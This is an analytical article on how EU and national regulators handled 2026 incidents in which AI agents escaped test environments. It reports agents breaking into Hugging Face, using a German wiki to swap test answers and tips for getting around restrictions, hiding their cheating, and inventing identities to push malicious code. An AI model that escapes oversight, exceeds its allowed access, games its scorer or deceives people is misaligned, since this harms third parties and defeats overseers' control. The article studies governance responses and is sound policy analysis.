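Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had still not reached one of the three organisations. The other two had not noticed the incidents, so a reporting system that relied on victims would have missed both.

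### Misbehaviour that fits no category

In early September, outside researchers revealed another incident. For two months in the spring, OpenAI's agents had used a dormant German wiki as a message board, writing about 18,000 posts. They exchanged answers to test questions and tips for getting around restrictions, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. The company said it had treated the episode as a research finding about misalignment rather than a security incident, and promised a framework for disclosing such cases.

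The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the episode fits none of the code's categories well, because the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm. OpenAI sent the Commission a report, but the Commission would not say when.

The case for reporting such near misses is strong, because agents had passed messages on OpenAI's internal server two months before the July break-in. But a duty to report every odd behaviour would produce more reports than a small office could handle, and might discourage developers from looking for such behaviour. A narrower rule could work if it required developers to report whenever an agent reaches a system outside its test, whether or not anyone is harmed.

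### The Commission's inquiries

Brussels drew criticism for its quiet first reaction. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Digital SME Alliance, a group representing small technology firms, describing Europe's response as silence. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, officials said that both developers had briefed them before going public. The officials would see whether to follow up formally, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

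MLex (2026) reports that by 7 September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the AI Act against developers of such models. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the break-ins, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the information requests and said officials were assessing the replies.

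Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer if it refuses. It has no practical means of removing a model that remains online. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who sits on Ireland's AI advisory council, told MLex that the AI Office can only impose fines because it cannot restrict a model's sale. This is only partly right, since the Commission can also request the measures in Article 93.

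According to The Next Web, 15 US states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, and California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

### Does the research exemption cover these tests?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI has a straightforward argument that this exemption covers the incident, because a prototype it never meant to sell did most of the damage, during a test. A defender could add that laboratories have to test dangerous abilities somewhere, and that punishing those who disclose accidents will discourage disclosure.

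The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did act in the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as something a provider sets out to do to gather data, which does not describe an escape well. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. His argument is persuasive given the Act's purpose, but a court would still need wording to support it.

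The Commission has suggested to MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. Recital 97 gives this some support, because it excludes purely internal use only if that use is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. The Commission would still have to show which rights the July break-ins affected.

It would be simpler to base a case on models that were already on sale, because the exemption ends when a model reaches the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was apparently on the market already, and two of the models in Anthropic's incidents may have been too. Article 55 also requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, not only from its sale. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, that the incidents were a failure of risk assessment during internal research. For OpenAI, relying on models already on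 sale would narrow the case from 700 agents to the small share that ran on Sol.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to settle its interpretation now. He thinks the Commission's plan to decide case by case leaves too much legal uncertainty. He also thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption did cover escaped agents.

### What the cyber agencies did

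National cyber agencies played a small part in the response. Hugging Face reported the incident to law enforcement, and neither its disclosure nor OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions a cyber agency. Germany's BSI joined other security agencies in warning that AI models make cyberattacks easier to automate, according to the OECD's *German Authorities Warn of Increased AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), an AI-generated summary.

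Britain's NCSC was closer to the incident that made AISI pause its own cyber tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions by agents, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended every run within an hour of the alarm. The NCSC was briefed the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

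If agents like OpenAI's broke into an Italian company covered by NIS2, the ACN would receive the victim's first report within a day of discovery. It could help with the clean-up, but the laboratory's report would go mainly to the AI Office. In July, the two companies made the connection by comparing stolen passwords and account names. The ACN and the AI Office could do the same if they exchanged such details within hours. They do not need a new law to agree on a procedure for this.

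### Failed isolation or loss of control

The Italian precondition and Article 15 mostly address threats from outsiders. In OpenAI's incident, the threat was the model the company was testing, so keeping out every outside attacker would not have prevented it. Some of the same controls, such as strict limits on outgoing traffic, would have helped, but only if the designers had planned for an attacker on the inside. For Hugging Face, however, the agents were ordinary outside attackers, and better security could have kept them out.

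Some of the evidence points to an ordinary failure of isolation. Anthropic's models had been told that everything around them was simulated. They used a connection someone had left open and got in with basic methods such as trying weak passwords. In July the company judged this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its customers' products have. It later found in tests that agents can be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. On this reading, the remedy is better isolation and quicker responses to alarms.

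The case for calling it a loss of control starts with what the agents did once they had the opportunity. OpenAI's agents defeated the barriers around them, recruited one another and tried to cover up their cheating, all without being asked. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but carried on. By 31 August Anthropic had changed its view. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites weak operational security and two alignment problems as causes: models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

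Anthropic supported this with an experiment in which it trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out and attack other simulated systems. The same model before that training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

For several days, nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents were attacking another company, which is literally a loss of control. The term can still suggest more than the evidence supports. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, and OpenAI shut them down once it understood what was happening. The agents attacked Hugging Face because of faulty training and were able to reach it because of poor isolation, so an investigator who accepts only new network controls as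 the remedy leaves the training fault unaddressed.

### The EU's action plan

The European Commission published its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* on 7 July 2026, the day before OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet. In the plan's summary, the Commission promises a stronger capacity to evaluate AI models before they go on the EU market. This capacity is planned for 2027 and would let the AI Office check a developer's safety claims with its own tests. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff for the office, subject to the 2027 budget.

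ENISA's main task is to work with the Commission on a blueprint for secure access to advanced AI for cybersecurity work. Access has been uneven. In September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It received Astra within about a week of release, but got access to Mythos five months after Anthropic first announced it. Agreed access terms could shorten such delays if developers accept them.

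The plan also includes a secure platform where organisations in critical sectors can test AI before using it. A water company could test a new pump controller there and might discover the missing pressure limit before it affects customers.

These measures might not have caught the July incident. Evaluation before sale comes too late for a model that causes damage inside the laboratory, and the EU's evaluators might never see a prototype that its developer doesn't plan to sell.
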